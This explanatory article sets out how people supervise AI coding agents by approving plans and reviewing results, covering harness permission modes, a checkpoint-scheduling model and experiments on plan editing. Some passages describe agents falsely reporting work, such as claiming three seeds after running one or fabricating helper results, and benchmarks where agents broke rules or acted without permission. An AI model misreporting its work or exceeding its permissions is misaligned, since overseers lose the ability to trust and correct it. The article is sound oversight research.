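# Reviewing an AI agent's plan before it acts and its results afterward

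## How plan approval and review of results work

Plan approval and review of results are two ways for a person to supervise an AI agent on a long task. In plan approval, the person reads the agent's intended steps, and can edit them, before allowing the agent to carry them out. In review of results, the person inspects the output after the agent has stopped. People may use one or both on the same task. Both are most common in software work, where an agent can run for minutes or hours with nobody watching.

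An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the program around the model. The model only produces text. The harness sends it the task and a list of tools, and the model outputs a request to use one, for instance to open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model outputs no more requests or the run reaches a limit. The smallest system in the study does this in roughly 100 lines of code, with the command line as its only tool.

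A plan is a list of the steps the agent intends to take, nearly always in ordinary language. When the agent runs, it leaves a trace, which is a record of its actions, the tools' outputs and the model's stated reasoning. If the agent changed existing files, comparing them with the old versions gives a diff, a list of the lines added or removed.

A developer can restrict an agent through the model or the harness, and the choice matters for supervision. An instruction such as "do not edit files" works only if the model complies, while a permission rule in the harness blocks the edit even if the model attempts it. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a practitioner's guide to one coding agent, Soldani (2026) calls the instruction a preference and the permission rule a control.

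### An example task

Suppose a researcher who trains small language models gives an agent this request: "Test whether the new learning-rate schedule improves our small model." The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and a schedule changes that rate during training. Researchers usually measure the outcome by the loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Training involves chance, and two runs with identical settings end at slightly different losses, so researchers repeat a run with several random seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator. The agent can access the training code, a folder of configuration files and a machine that runs the training.

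### Plan approval, step by step

The agent begins by reading the training script, the configuration files and the logs of earlier runs, without changing anything. It may also ask questions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose lead component first judges whether the request is clear and, if it is not, asks the user a question. Here a good question would be what "improves" means. If the agent does not ask, it assumes a meaning, and that assumption becomes part of the plan.

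Next the agent writes the plan. For the researcher's request it might be this:

1. Train the model with the current schedule and its existing settings, using three seeds.
2. Try four peak learning rates with the new schedule, keep the best, and train with three seeds.
3. Compare the average final loss of the two schedules and report the difference.

Plans for software usually name files as well. A training course from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, includes a sample plan for a web page where insurance customers can check a claim. The plan lists the three files that will change, the order of work, a risk (another system accepts only 50 requests a second), and the proof of success (a test covering four claim states and a screenshot that matches an approved design). Soldani also wants a plan to state its exclusions, the decisions still open, its effects outside the project,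 and a way to undo the work before anyone approves it. Spec-driven development takes this idea further by having people approve a written statement of what the finished software must do before agents write the code.

The person reads the plan and changes it, sends it back or accepts it. In Magentic-UI, the user can edit the steps directly or type a message asking for a change, and nothing runs until the user presses "Accept" or types the word. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain-language steps because fewer users could follow a plan written as a Python program, though a program would give the agent more flexibility.

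Once the agent starts acting, Magentic-UI shows a progress bar for the plan's steps and groups the agent's actions by step, so the user can still pause and intervene.

### What plan mode enforces

Claude Code has a plan mode that follows this sequence. People have disagreed about how strictly it limits the agent to reading without making changes.

The software developer Armin Ronacher read the implementation of Claude Code's plan mode in December 2025 and reported in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) that a plan was an ordinary text file, which the model wrote to a folder set aside for plans. When the user entered the mode, the harness inserted a short prompt that prohibited any change to the system except edits to the plan file. The prompt also suggested four phases: understand the request, design an approach, review it against the request, and write the final plan. Reminders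 followed at intervals. Ronacher had expected the tools to become read-only, but the editing tools stayed available throughout, and the model apparently used one of them to write the plan. As far as he could tell, only the prompt kept the agent from making other changes.

*Plan Mode*, a chapter of an online book about Claude Code source code that circulated in 2026, gives the opposite account, that the permission system intercepts write operations before they run. Both descriptions may be right. The code in that chapter dates from March 2026 or later, so Anthropic may have changed the mechanism by then. The harness can also refuse to run a tool that remains on the model's list. Ronacher also wrote that he habitually gives the agent every permission, a setup in which Anthropic still documents no block.

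According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code refuse edits to the user's source files until the user approves the plan. Shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, can also alter files but follow separate rules. Where auto mode is available, a second model, called the classifier, reviews each command and allows or blocks it. Otherwise, any command outside a built-in read-only set needs the user's permission. These restrictions don't apply in a session that the user started with the option to bypass permissions. The model is still told to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit or a command, the harness runs it, with a few safeguards such as a prompt before deleting critical folders. Anthropic's training course omits this exception, stating that Claude cannot edit files before the engineer accepts the plan.

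Soldani checked the documentation again on 12 November 2026, against version 2.1.322, and reports the same block and the same exception. He adds that if the agent can control a browser, the documented prompts during planning cover opening a new tab and recording the screen, but not clicks or typing.

Within those limits, the harness now prevents the agent from editing source files before the plan is approved. The plan's content still depends on how the model follows its prompt, including whether the agent reads the right configuration files, considers how to tune the baseline or mentions seeds.

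Other agents block different actions during planning. xAI's *Plan Mode*, dated July 2026, describes a coding agent that rejects every edit tool except on the plan file, even if the user has chosen to approve everything automatically. Shell commands can still write to files, and the mode does not restrict edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a mode that removes editing and the command line from the tool list but leaves all connected external tools in place. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes the strictest of these designs, in which a separate planning subagent receives only read-only tools. The agent's developers had first tried a planning mode that could be switched on and off, but the agent sometimes got stuck in it until a person intervened.

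| Agent | What the harness refuses during planning | What can still make changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary session | Edits to source files | Shell commands that the classifier or the user allows |
| Claude Code, bypass available | Very little | Almost any edit or command the model attempts |
| xAI's agent | Edit tools, except on the plan file | Shell commands that write files; subagents |
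| Continue | Edits and all terminal commands | External tools, if they are able to write |
| Terminal agent with separate planner | All writing, since the planner has no tool for it | Nothing on the planner's tool list |

When the plan is ready, Claude Code lets the user approve it and start work in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or keep the agent planning and explain what to change. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor before the agent proceeds. *Plan Mode* reproduces the message that the model receives after approval. The message contains a note that the model can start coding, the location of the saved plan, and the plan's full text, with a label if the user edited it in the web interface.

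After approval, the plan is text for the model to follow. The option the user picked, not the steps in the plan, determines which actions the permission settings allow. Soldani warns that approving a plan "is not blanket permission for any method". Some harnesses also remind the model of the plan as it works. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reinserts the current plan before every call to the model, but the model can revise that plan through a tool without needing the person's approval.

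### Permission prompts for single actions

A permission prompt, like plan approval, stops the agent until the user answers, but it covers only the one action the agent is about to take. In Claude Code's Manual mode, most file edits, shell commands and network requests each produce a prompt. Our researcher would see the command that starts a single training run, including the name of a configuration file, and would decide only about that command. Soldani recommends asking which files, account or host the command touches, and whether the user can reverse it. If she knew the files well, our researcher might spot a wrong file name, but she would not learn from the prompt whether anyone had tuned the baseline.

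In many sessions, no person reads these prompts any more. Auto mode, which hands them to the classifier, appeared as a research preview in Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). According to Soldani, it is now the default mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every subscription tier, with a few exceptions. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to stem from hostile text the agent has read. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

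Plan approval remains even when the agent stops prompting the user to approve individual actions. xAI specifies that its automatic modes do not skip plan review, and Magentic-UI likewise treats approval of risky actions as separate from planning. A user can therefore approve a plan carefully and then let the agent act for several hours without reading any of its actions.

An approval is also valid only if a person gave it. According to Anthropic's change log for 8 July 2026, notifications from background tasks now include an explicit statement that no human input has occurred. This is meant to prevent agents from acting on fabricated approvals in the transcript.

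### Review of results, step by step

In the second workflow, the researcher makes the same request and lets the agent proceed. The agent may well write a plan for its own use, but nobody reads it before the agent starts work. The agent adds the new schedule to the code, prepares configuration files, starts the training runs, collects the losses and stops. Claude Code has a mode for this, in which file edits inside the working folder need no permission. Anthropic recommends it to people who would rather review the changes afterwards than approve each one.

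The agent then reports, typically in a few paragraphs with the main numbers. Soldani advises users to ask the agent to list the files it changed, the checks it actually ran and their output, the remaining limitations, and every effect outside the project. He also advises telling the agent not to describe a check that did not run. The base prompt in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* includes a similar instruction: "Only claim a test passed if you ran it." Both are instructions to the model, so neither guarantees an accurate report.

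After reading the agent's report, the reviewer turns to the evidence, which in software work usually means starting with the diff. Claude Code displays the diff on command, and since 3 September 2026 it can also do so in a panel beside the conversation while the agent is still editing. For the researcher's task, the diff would show the code for the new schedule and any changes to existing configuration files. It would show little about the training runs, which can take place without changes to the source code, so the reviewer would need to check their logs and saved losses. If the project has automated tests, their output shows whether the code behaves as the tests expect, but not whether the experiment was any good.

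The trace is the fullest and longest record. It lists the commands in order, so the researcher could count the runs the agent started for each schedule and see which file it used for each. In Magentic-UI, the user can open the actions under every step or ask the agent follow-up questions. Asking is quicker, but the answers come from the agent being reviewed.

The person then accepts the work, asks for corrections or discards it. Restoring the old files is easy if the project keeps earlier versions, but an email the agent has sent cannot be reliably taken back, and computing time it has used cannot be recovered. The difficulty of undoing mistakes found this late is a major reason to check earlier. A person can also have the agent stop at checkpoints during the run so that someone can check the work so far.

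### Five kinds of error

The researcher's task can go wrong in five ways that differ in where the mistake enters.

- A misunderstood goal: the agent pursues something other than what the person wanted. The researcher cared about training speed, meaning whether the new schedule reaches the same loss in fewer steps. The agent compares the loss at the end of training.
- A flawed plan: the agent has the right goal, but its steps cannot achieve it. It tries four peak learning rates with the new schedule and leaves the baseline, the current schedule that serves as the comparison, untuned. Any improvement may then come from the tuning.
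- An execution error: the agent attempts the intended step and gets it wrong. It starts the baseline runs with the configuration file of a larger model.
- A departure from plan: the agent skips, adds, reorders or replaces steps. The plan had three seeds for each schedule, and the agent runs one.
- A false report: the agent describes something that did not happen. It ran one seed and writes that the result is an average over three.

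The first two are already present in the three-step plan above, which measures final loss and tunes only the new schedule. An agent could carry out that plan faithfully, report on it honestly, and still not answer the researcher's question. The wrong configuration file, the missing seeds and the false sentence arise only after approval, so even a careful review of the plan could not uncover them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, also distinguishes the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where its conditions arose. The researcher may first notice the misunderstood goal when she opens the report and finds no figures on speed, though the mistake goes back to the wording of her request.

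Departures need more care than the other four, because some of them are sensible. An agent plans from what it can see, and Chen and colleagues point out that relevant facts may be hidden, delayed or out of date. For example, permission requests appear after the plan exists, and some conditions show only once a tool has run. If a colleague had taken most of the shared machine in the meantime, the agent could reasonably run one seed instead of three and say so, but claiming to have run three would add a false report to the departure.

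An agent can give a false report without intending to deceive. For example, on 15 July 2026 Anthropic changed how Claude reports on helper agents working in the background, according to the company's change log. Claude now gives the status of those still running and waits for them to finish "instead of fabricating results".

### What the person reads, and what she knows

The plans that users are asked to approve are usually short. *Plan Mode* quotes a comment in the Claude Code source with figures for the two weeks to 2 March 2026, from a sample of 26.3 million. The median plan had 4,906 characters, or around 800 words, which would take three to four minutes to read at an ordinary speed and longer to check against the code. One plan in ten exceeded 11,617 characters. Users rejected 20% of plans under 2,000 characters and 50% of those above 20,000. The chapter treats this as a sign that longer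 plans are not better, but harder tasks probably also lead to longer plans, and the figures cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

The person reviewing a plan knows her own purpose and often knows facts the agent has not found. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to go to Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger. Our researcher knows that she wants speed. To notice the untuned baseline, she also needs to know how people compare training methods. At this stage, neither she nor the agent knows how the runs will turn out.

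Review of results has no typical length. The report may take a minute to read. The time needed for the diff depends on its size and how well the reader knows the code, and the trace of a run that lasted several hours could take an afternoon. The researcher now has the losses and the logs, where she may find something that no plan could have contained, such as a run that became unstable halfway through. She has to know or look up which configuration file was right to find the wrong one, and she has to count the runs in the logs or the trace to find the missing seeds, because the report gives the number as three.

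## What theory says about when to check an agent's work

A person reviewing a plan can see the agent's goal and method, but not what will happen when the agent acts. Inspecting the result afterward shows what the agent produced, though the reviewer may still miss how the agent got there. Most theoretical arguments for either review depend on this difference and on the resources needed to review the work and redo it.

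### What each review can see

The five errors in the learning-rate experiment look quite different depending on what the researcher reads.

| Error | Plan | Report and final numbers | Diff, logs and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal: final loss instead of speed | Visible if the plan names the measure | Visible to a reader who looks for speed figures | Visible, but no easier to spot |
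| Flawed plan: untuned baseline | Visible to a reader who knows how to compare training methods | Hidden behind a better loss | Visible in the configuration files |
| Execution error: wrong configuration file | Absent | Hidden unless a number looks odd | Visible on checking the file name |
| Departure from plan: one seed instead of three | Absent | Hidden unless the agent mentions it | Visible on comparing the runs with the plan |
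| False report: "average over three" | Absent | Hidden | Visible on counting the runs |

Reading plans is useful because some errors are much easier to see in a plan, even though result review can in principle catch all five and plan approval only the first two. The untuned baseline takes up one line of a three-step plan. After the run, the researcher would have to work out from a folder of configuration files that the baseline was never tuned, and the improved loss would give her little reason to be suspicious.

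An approved plan also helps with the later review because it gives the reviewer something to compare the trace with. For example, if the approved plan was to run three seeds, the reviewer can tell that a run with only one departed from it.

Only evidence from outside the agent's own account can expose a false report. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) include this in their definition of "verifiable", which requires that someone can check success, compliance with policy and important side effects without relying on the model's narrative. They find that the evidence that agents can now act in more places is stronger than the evidence that anyone can verify what agents do there.

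Tests show that checking only an agent's outcome can miss many broken rules. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases and scores both the outcome and the procedure. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 runs the agent lacked a permission it needed, in 126 it acted or sent a message without the necessary evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited (some runs had more than one kind of violation). The share of successful runs with a broken rule rose from 11% on easy cases to 45% on hard ones. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, but 36% of its completed cases involved a violation, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

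*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such runs "corrupt successes" and estimates that they made up about 27% of GPT-5's successes and more than three quarters of a Mistral model's. Its criteria also cover whether the agent followed the user's intent and answered the question.

Some of these violations matter more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores. The most common violation, accounting for 449 of 723 instances, was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. The rules prohibited this, but it doesn't necessarily affect the outcome. In 11 instances, the agent wrote out a sum as text instead of using the required calculator. Those totals may have been right, but an agent that does this could get a later one wrong. A reviewer who reads only the final state can't tell which violations were harmless and which could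 have caused an error but happened not to.

### The case against reading plans

A serious argument against plan approval is that it wastes the reviewer's time. The agent writes the plan before it has changed any code or seen any new data, so both the plan and the reviewer's edits to it are speculation.

Software engineers have made similar points about human projects. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, generally favour early checking, but they accept that interactive systems turn out better when the requirements emerge from prototypes. They add that the resulting changes shouldn't count as avoidable defects. Jones, in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, observes that people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try working software, and that some coding mistakes only turn up once the parts run together.

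The argument is stronger against some parts of a plan than others. Nothing the agent discovers will change whether the researcher wants speed or a low final loss, or the principle that both schedules should get the same amount of tuning. But the learning rates and the number of seeds might well change once the runs start. So a reviewer can hold the agent to the goal and the terms of the comparison, and treat the rest as provisional. A planning mode also lets the agent read the code first, so the plan relies less on guesses about the code, though it is still a guess about the runs.

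The objection seems right when people can't say what they want until they see a version of it, as with the look of a web page. They will then learn more from a quick throwaway run than from a plan.

### A model of where to put checkpoints

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of after which steps in a fixed sequence an agent should stop for a person to check. Its model picks the checkpoints that minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly.

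The model is based on a pattern observed when eight people supervised agents. At a checkpoint, the person checks whether the current state is right. If it is wrong, she goes back to the last step she verified and inspects each later step in turn until she finds the first error. She corrects the agent's instructions for that step, and the agent redoes it and everything after it.

Each step has a known probability of success. Once a step goes wrong, every later state counts as wrong too, so the chance that a stretch of work is right is the product of its steps' probabilities. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of cost is the same for every step, the expected remaining time is:

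T(i, j) = c + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [(m − i)d + x + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

Here c, d, x and r are the times to confirm, diagnose, correct and redo one step. P(i, j) is the probability that steps i + 1 through j all succeed. F(i, m) is the probability that step m is the first to fail, and the sum runs over every m from i + 1 to j. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all choices of j, which is the expected time if the agent stops at the best places from then on.

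The check adds c to the total whatever the outcome. If no step has failed, the person continues from step j. If step m was the first to fail, she inspects m − i steps and corrects one, the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps, and only the steps before m remain verified. The formula leaves out the first execution of each step because every schedule includes it. The solver also drops x because someone has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

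Since nothing remains to be done after the last step has passed its check, V is zero there, and the solver works backwards. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with five steps whose success probabilities are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and with every cost set to 1. Suppose that only step 5 remains. The check costs 1. With probability 0.15 the step has failed, which costs 1 to diagnose and 1 to redo, and the situation repeats. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives 1.3 / 0.85, or about 1.53. That value feeds into the calculation for V(3), and so on back to the start:

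| Last verified step | Next check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The best schedule is to check after step 2 and at the end, which takes an expected 7.5 units of time. Checking after every step would take 9.0, and checking only at the end, including after each repair, would take 9.7. (The 8.89 in the top row is lower than 9.7 because that calculation allows a switch to the better schedule after the first error.) The early check saves time because the two weakest steps come first, and a mistake in either spoils everything built on it.

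Zhou and colleagues give the best next checkpoint as 2 for a start at 1, 3 for a start at 2, and 5 for a start at 3. This agrees with the table if a start at 1 means the agent is about to run step 1, not that the person has just verified it.

In their simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, the model puts a check after nearly every step when each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when each succeeds 99% of the time. If four steps in the middle are unusually error-prone, the checks cluster there. The checks are further apart when confirming takes longer, or when diagnosing or redoing takes less time. The model's schedule was slightly faster than the best of the schedules with randomly placed checks in all three task domains, over 5,000 simulated runs per schedule. An experiment with 48 participants also found that the model's schedule saved time compared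 with checking only at the end.

The model makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that the person never misjudges a state, that the success probabilities are known, and that a corrected step is no more likely to succeed than a first attempt. It also assumes that the agent can redo anything, and the only loss it counts is time.

The most important assumption for plan approval is that the state before the first step is correct by definition, so the model never places a check there. The model covers checkpoints and result review, but not review of the plan itself. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues do suggest that agents should present a plan for review first, because early errors often come from poorly communicated goals.

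One way to include the plan is to treat writing it as step 1. With the figures above, if reading the plan takes as long as checking any other step, an extra check there is slightly worse than waiting until step 2 (an expected total of 7.69 against 7.51). If reading it takes less than about 0.82 of a unit, checking the plan is better. At half a unit, the expected total falls to about 7.05, and the next check moves from step 2 to step 3. These figures still assume that the plan is wrong 30% of the time and that the reader catches every bad one.

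### An invented example with imperfect reviewers

Real reviewers miss things, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how much that matters. A run takes 60 minutes. The plan is bad 20% of the time and, independently, the execution fails 20% of the time, so 64% of runs go well (0.8 × 0.8). Reading the plan takes 3 minutes and catches 60% of bad plans, which the person fixes without adding any time. Reviewing the result takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of failed runs, which the agent then reruns correctly.

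| Reviews | Undetected failures | Person's time | Expected total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0 min | 60 min |
| Plan only | 26.4% | 3 min | 63 min |
| Result only | 7.2% | 15 min | 92.3 min |
| Both | 5.3% | 18 min | 90.7 min |

Result review accounts for most of the reduction in failures here, because it can catch both kinds and catches more of them. But for someone who does only one of the two reviews, reading the plan lowers the failure rate by 3.2 percentage points per minute of attention, compared with 1.9 for result review. A person with three minutes to spare would probably do better to spend them on the plan.

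If a reviewer will check the result anyway, reading the plan first saves her time only if it prevents enough reruns. It prevents one when the plan is bad (20%), she notices (60%), the execution would have gone well (80%) and she would have caught the failure afterwards (80%), which together happen in 7.68% of tasks. Three minutes of reading saves time on average only if a rerun takes longer than 3 / 0.0768, or about 39 minutes. If she skims and catches only 20% of bad plans, the threshold rises to about 117 minutes.

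The saving is also mostly the agent's time. The person spends 18 minutes instead of 15. Even if each rerun took her another 15 minutes to review, the reruns avoided would save her only about one minute per task on average.

The weakest assumption is probably that result review catches every kind of failure equally well. The untuned baseline, for example, produces a good-looking number, so it may be harder to catch from the results. Suppose result review catches only 40% of runs with a bad plan, but still 80% of other failed runs. Undetected failures are then 15.2% with result review alone and 8.5% with both reviews. Reading the plan removes almost half of the failures that result review would miss, but it saves less time, and the break-even rerun rises to about 104 minutes. Reading a plan is therefore more useful for catching errors, and less useful for saving time, when a bad plan is harder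 to recognise from its results.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Result review helps in this example because the agent can run the task again. Suppose instead that each run ends with an email to a customer, and that a failed run sends a wrong one. If the person reviews the work only after the email is sent, customers still receive wrong emails 36% of the time, though she knows about most of them and can apologise. Reading the plan before the agent acts lowers the rate to 26.4%, and adding a review after sending doesn't lower it further.

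If the agent prepares everything and stops before sending, the same 15-minute review lowers the rate to 7.2%, or to 5.3% when combined with plan review. So for irreversible actions, checking nearly finished work can help more than approving the plan, if the check comes before the action.

The five-step example gives a rough estimate of the time such a check adds. Under the fastest schedule, the agent runs steps 3, 4 and 5 without stopping. If step 5 sends the email, there is a 23.5% chance that the email is based on a mistake in step 3 or 4. A compulsory check after step 4 removes that risk, if the person judges correctly, and raises the expected time from 7.51 to 7.95 units. The person would still need to see the email itself, including its recipient, to catch a mistake in step 5.

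Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model includes only time, and they suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Their examples include permanently deleting a file and sending a message to the wrong person. Zhu and Cai point out that researchers have often tested recovery only in environments they can reset, so success there is weak evidence that agents can recover from actions with lasting effects.

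### Is early correction really cheapest?

Much of the enthusiasm for plans comes from an old belief in software engineering that mistakes cost more to fix the longer they last. The engineer Barry Boehm described the effect in 1976 and published the best-known curve of it in 1981, with data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. One sentence in a requirements document can determine hundreds of lines of code and their tests and manuals, so someone who changes the sentence late has to change all of those too. Boehm and Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, though they thought the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems.

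The claim that delayed issues are harder to resolve has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation they found to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. They also examined a table of nine supposed studies of the effect and found that only one had real project data. The newsletter Computer Things reports that a widely copied chart of the 100-fold increase is credited to an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" study that doesn't exist. Berry, in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, traced the same numbers to a 1992 textbook, which credits them to IBM course notes from 1981.

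Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, with logs of more than 47,000 defects. Developers had recorded the project phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. The time per defect was the total time spent on the relevant review or test divided by the number of defects it found, so it includes the time spent looking for them.

Design mistakes took a median of 11 minutes to resolve in a design review and 13 in system testing. Requirements mistakes took 13 minutes in a requirements review, 10 in unit testing (tests of single components), 33 in integration testing (tests of the components together) and 24 in system testing. Only one combination of phases was slower by a statistically significant amount. Planning mistakes found in unit testing took 24 minutes instead of 8. Even among the slowest tenth of fixes, no increase was close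 to a factor of 100.

This is good evidence that fix times don't always rise steeply with delay, but weaker evidence that delay has no effect. The fix times varied so widely that the test could not distinguish 13 minutes from 33. All the teams used the same development method, which has people review their work after each phase, and they removed 44% of the defects before coding began. The projects were mostly small, with a median length of about two months. The data also end at delivery, whereas Boehm and Basili's ratio concerns defects found after it. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies had found steep rises before delivery as well. They suggest that the effect may still occur in very large systems, or that modern tools and methods have reduced it.

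Other data fall in between. Jones plotted about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and found that fix time rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. On that curve, a mistake found four phases late takes about twice as long to fix as one found one phase late. Berry lists a 2016 study in which requirements mistakes cost 6.7 times as much to fix during testing, and a 2017 study with an average ratio of 24. It seems that late fixes usually take somewhat more time or money, and sometimes far more, and that no single multiplier applies across projects.

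Jones also objects that claims about the savings from early detection tend to ignore the effort of detecting mistakes early. This objection applies directly to plan approval. In the invented example, the person spends three minutes reading the plan for every task, including the 80% with a good plan.

All of these figures come from people fixing software, and the effort involved changes when an agent writes the code. Berry argues that a team whose code rests on wrong requirements should throw it away, finish the requirements and start again, but that no manager will give up the investment. A manager loses much less by discarding code that an agent wrote in twenty minutes. Berry also hypothesises that correcting a model's code takes a team more work than correcting its own, because nobody on the team knows the model's code. This is untested, but if he is right, it is another reason to rerun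 the task with better instructions instead of patching the output.

Reading a plan saves less time when reruns are short. In the invented example, reading the plan takes three minutes. If a rerun takes 10 minutes, this saves less than a minute of rerunning on average, but if a rerun takes 10 hours, it saves about 46 minutes. The length of a rerun depends on what the agent is running. An agent can rewrite the code for a learning-rate schedule in minutes, but retraining the models takes as much time and computing power as training them did the first time.

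In the example, undetected failures fall from 7.2% to 5.3% when the person also reads the plan, whether a rerun takes a minute or a week. The rerun time makes no difference because a researcher who believes a report of a lower loss has no reason to ask for another run.

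## Experiments in which people approve or edit plans

In a large experiment on plan approval, people fell well short of both assumptions in the invented example, that a reader catches 60% of bad plans and that she never spoils a good one. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent as an assistant for everyday tasks. They varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan and whether participants could correct its actions.

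### How the experiment worked

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person belonged to one of four groups of 60 to 64. One group could change nothing, one could edit only the plan, one could correct only the actions, and one could do both. This design separates the effect of editing plans from the effect of correcting actions.

Everyone worked through the same six tasks in a simulation, so no real money moved. The tasks were exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a week in Japan. He and colleagues picked them so that the agent's plan was flawed in the first three and perfect in the other three. People in a small pilot study had also rated the first three as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of higher stakes from that of a worse plan.

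The agent wrote a numbered plan with up to three levels of detail. It then turned each top-level step into exactly one action, such as a bank transfer, using details from the sub-steps. People who could edit the plan had buttons to add, delete or split a step, and could retype the text. People who could correct actions saw each action before it ran, and could let it proceed, comment on it or specify a different one by hand. Correcting actions this way resembles answering permission prompts more than reviewing a finished result.

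The researchers rated every plan on a five-point scale:

- 5: covers all the requirements and gives every necessary detail
- 4: covers the requirements, but a detail that an action needs is missing or wrong
- 3: covers the requirements, but at least one step points to the wrong action
- 2: covers the requirements, but breaks the format rules, for example by putting two actions in one top-level step
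- 1: fails to cover the requirements

They also asked each person, yes or no, whether she trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Calibrated trust means trusting what is right and distrusting what is wrong, and for plans they scored it like this:

Calibrated trust = 1 if (yes and rating = 5) or (no and rating < 5), and 0 otherwise

She also answered a similar question about the execution, and her answer was compared with whether the result was correct. Half of the original plans were perfect, so someone who trusted all six would score 0.5 on average.

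### Three tasks with different errors

The table gives the share of runs that ended with a correct result. Harmless extra actions, such as an additional flight search, did not count as errors.

| Task | Rating of the agent's plan | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency exchange | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
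| 3. Television repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| 5. Flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| 6. Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In task 1, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and, separately, sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions under one top-level step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained that each transaction needed its own step, but only about 12% of the people who could edit the plan, and so could split the step in two, ended up with a correct result. Correcting the agent's actions didn't help people who had to keep the original plan, because it had no step left for the second transaction and nobody could add one once the agent had started.

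This flaw is odd because the plan made sense in ordinary English, and only a reader who remembered the format rule had a reason to object. But it shows that a person can understand every sentence of a plan and still misjudge it if she doesn't know how the agent turns steps into actions.

In Task 4, by contrast, people who could edit the plan did worse. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday except Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan was already perfect. Of the people who couldn't edit it, 92% got the right alarms, compared with 78% of those who could, a statistically significant difference. When He and colleagues excluded the cases in which editing had lowered a plan's rating, the two editing groups did about as well as the others (94% and 88%, against 95% and 89%). This makes it fairly clear that the edits caused the harm.

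It's less clear why people spoiled good plans. Across all the tasks, they used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. Deleting a sub-step that looked redundant could remove a time or date the agent needed, which may explain some of the damage. People in a study about editing plans may also feel they ought to edit something, which would make the experiment exaggerate the harm.

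In task 6, the agent had to propose itineraries for Japan, choose one and book hotels. The plan was perfect here too, but the agent usually chose route 1 when only route 2 matched the request. Nobody could have found this mistake in the plan, because the itineraries didn't exist until the agent carried out the first step. Letting people correct actions raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among those with no say over the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could edit it, an effect that was also statistically significant. Still, more than three quarters of the people who could have corrected the choice ended up with a wrong result.

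In this experiment, about one in three runs that started from a perfect plan still ended with a wrong result (235 of 717). Nearly all of these runs failed because the agent got a detail of an action wrong or could not produce a valid action.

### Plausible plans and misplaced trust

People rarely distrusted the flawed plans. The next table covers the group that could not change anything, in which everyone saw the same six plans. The trust figures for tasks 1 to 3 follow from the calibrated trust scores, because anyone who did not distrust a flawed plan must have trusted it.

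| Task | Rating of the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| 2. Credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
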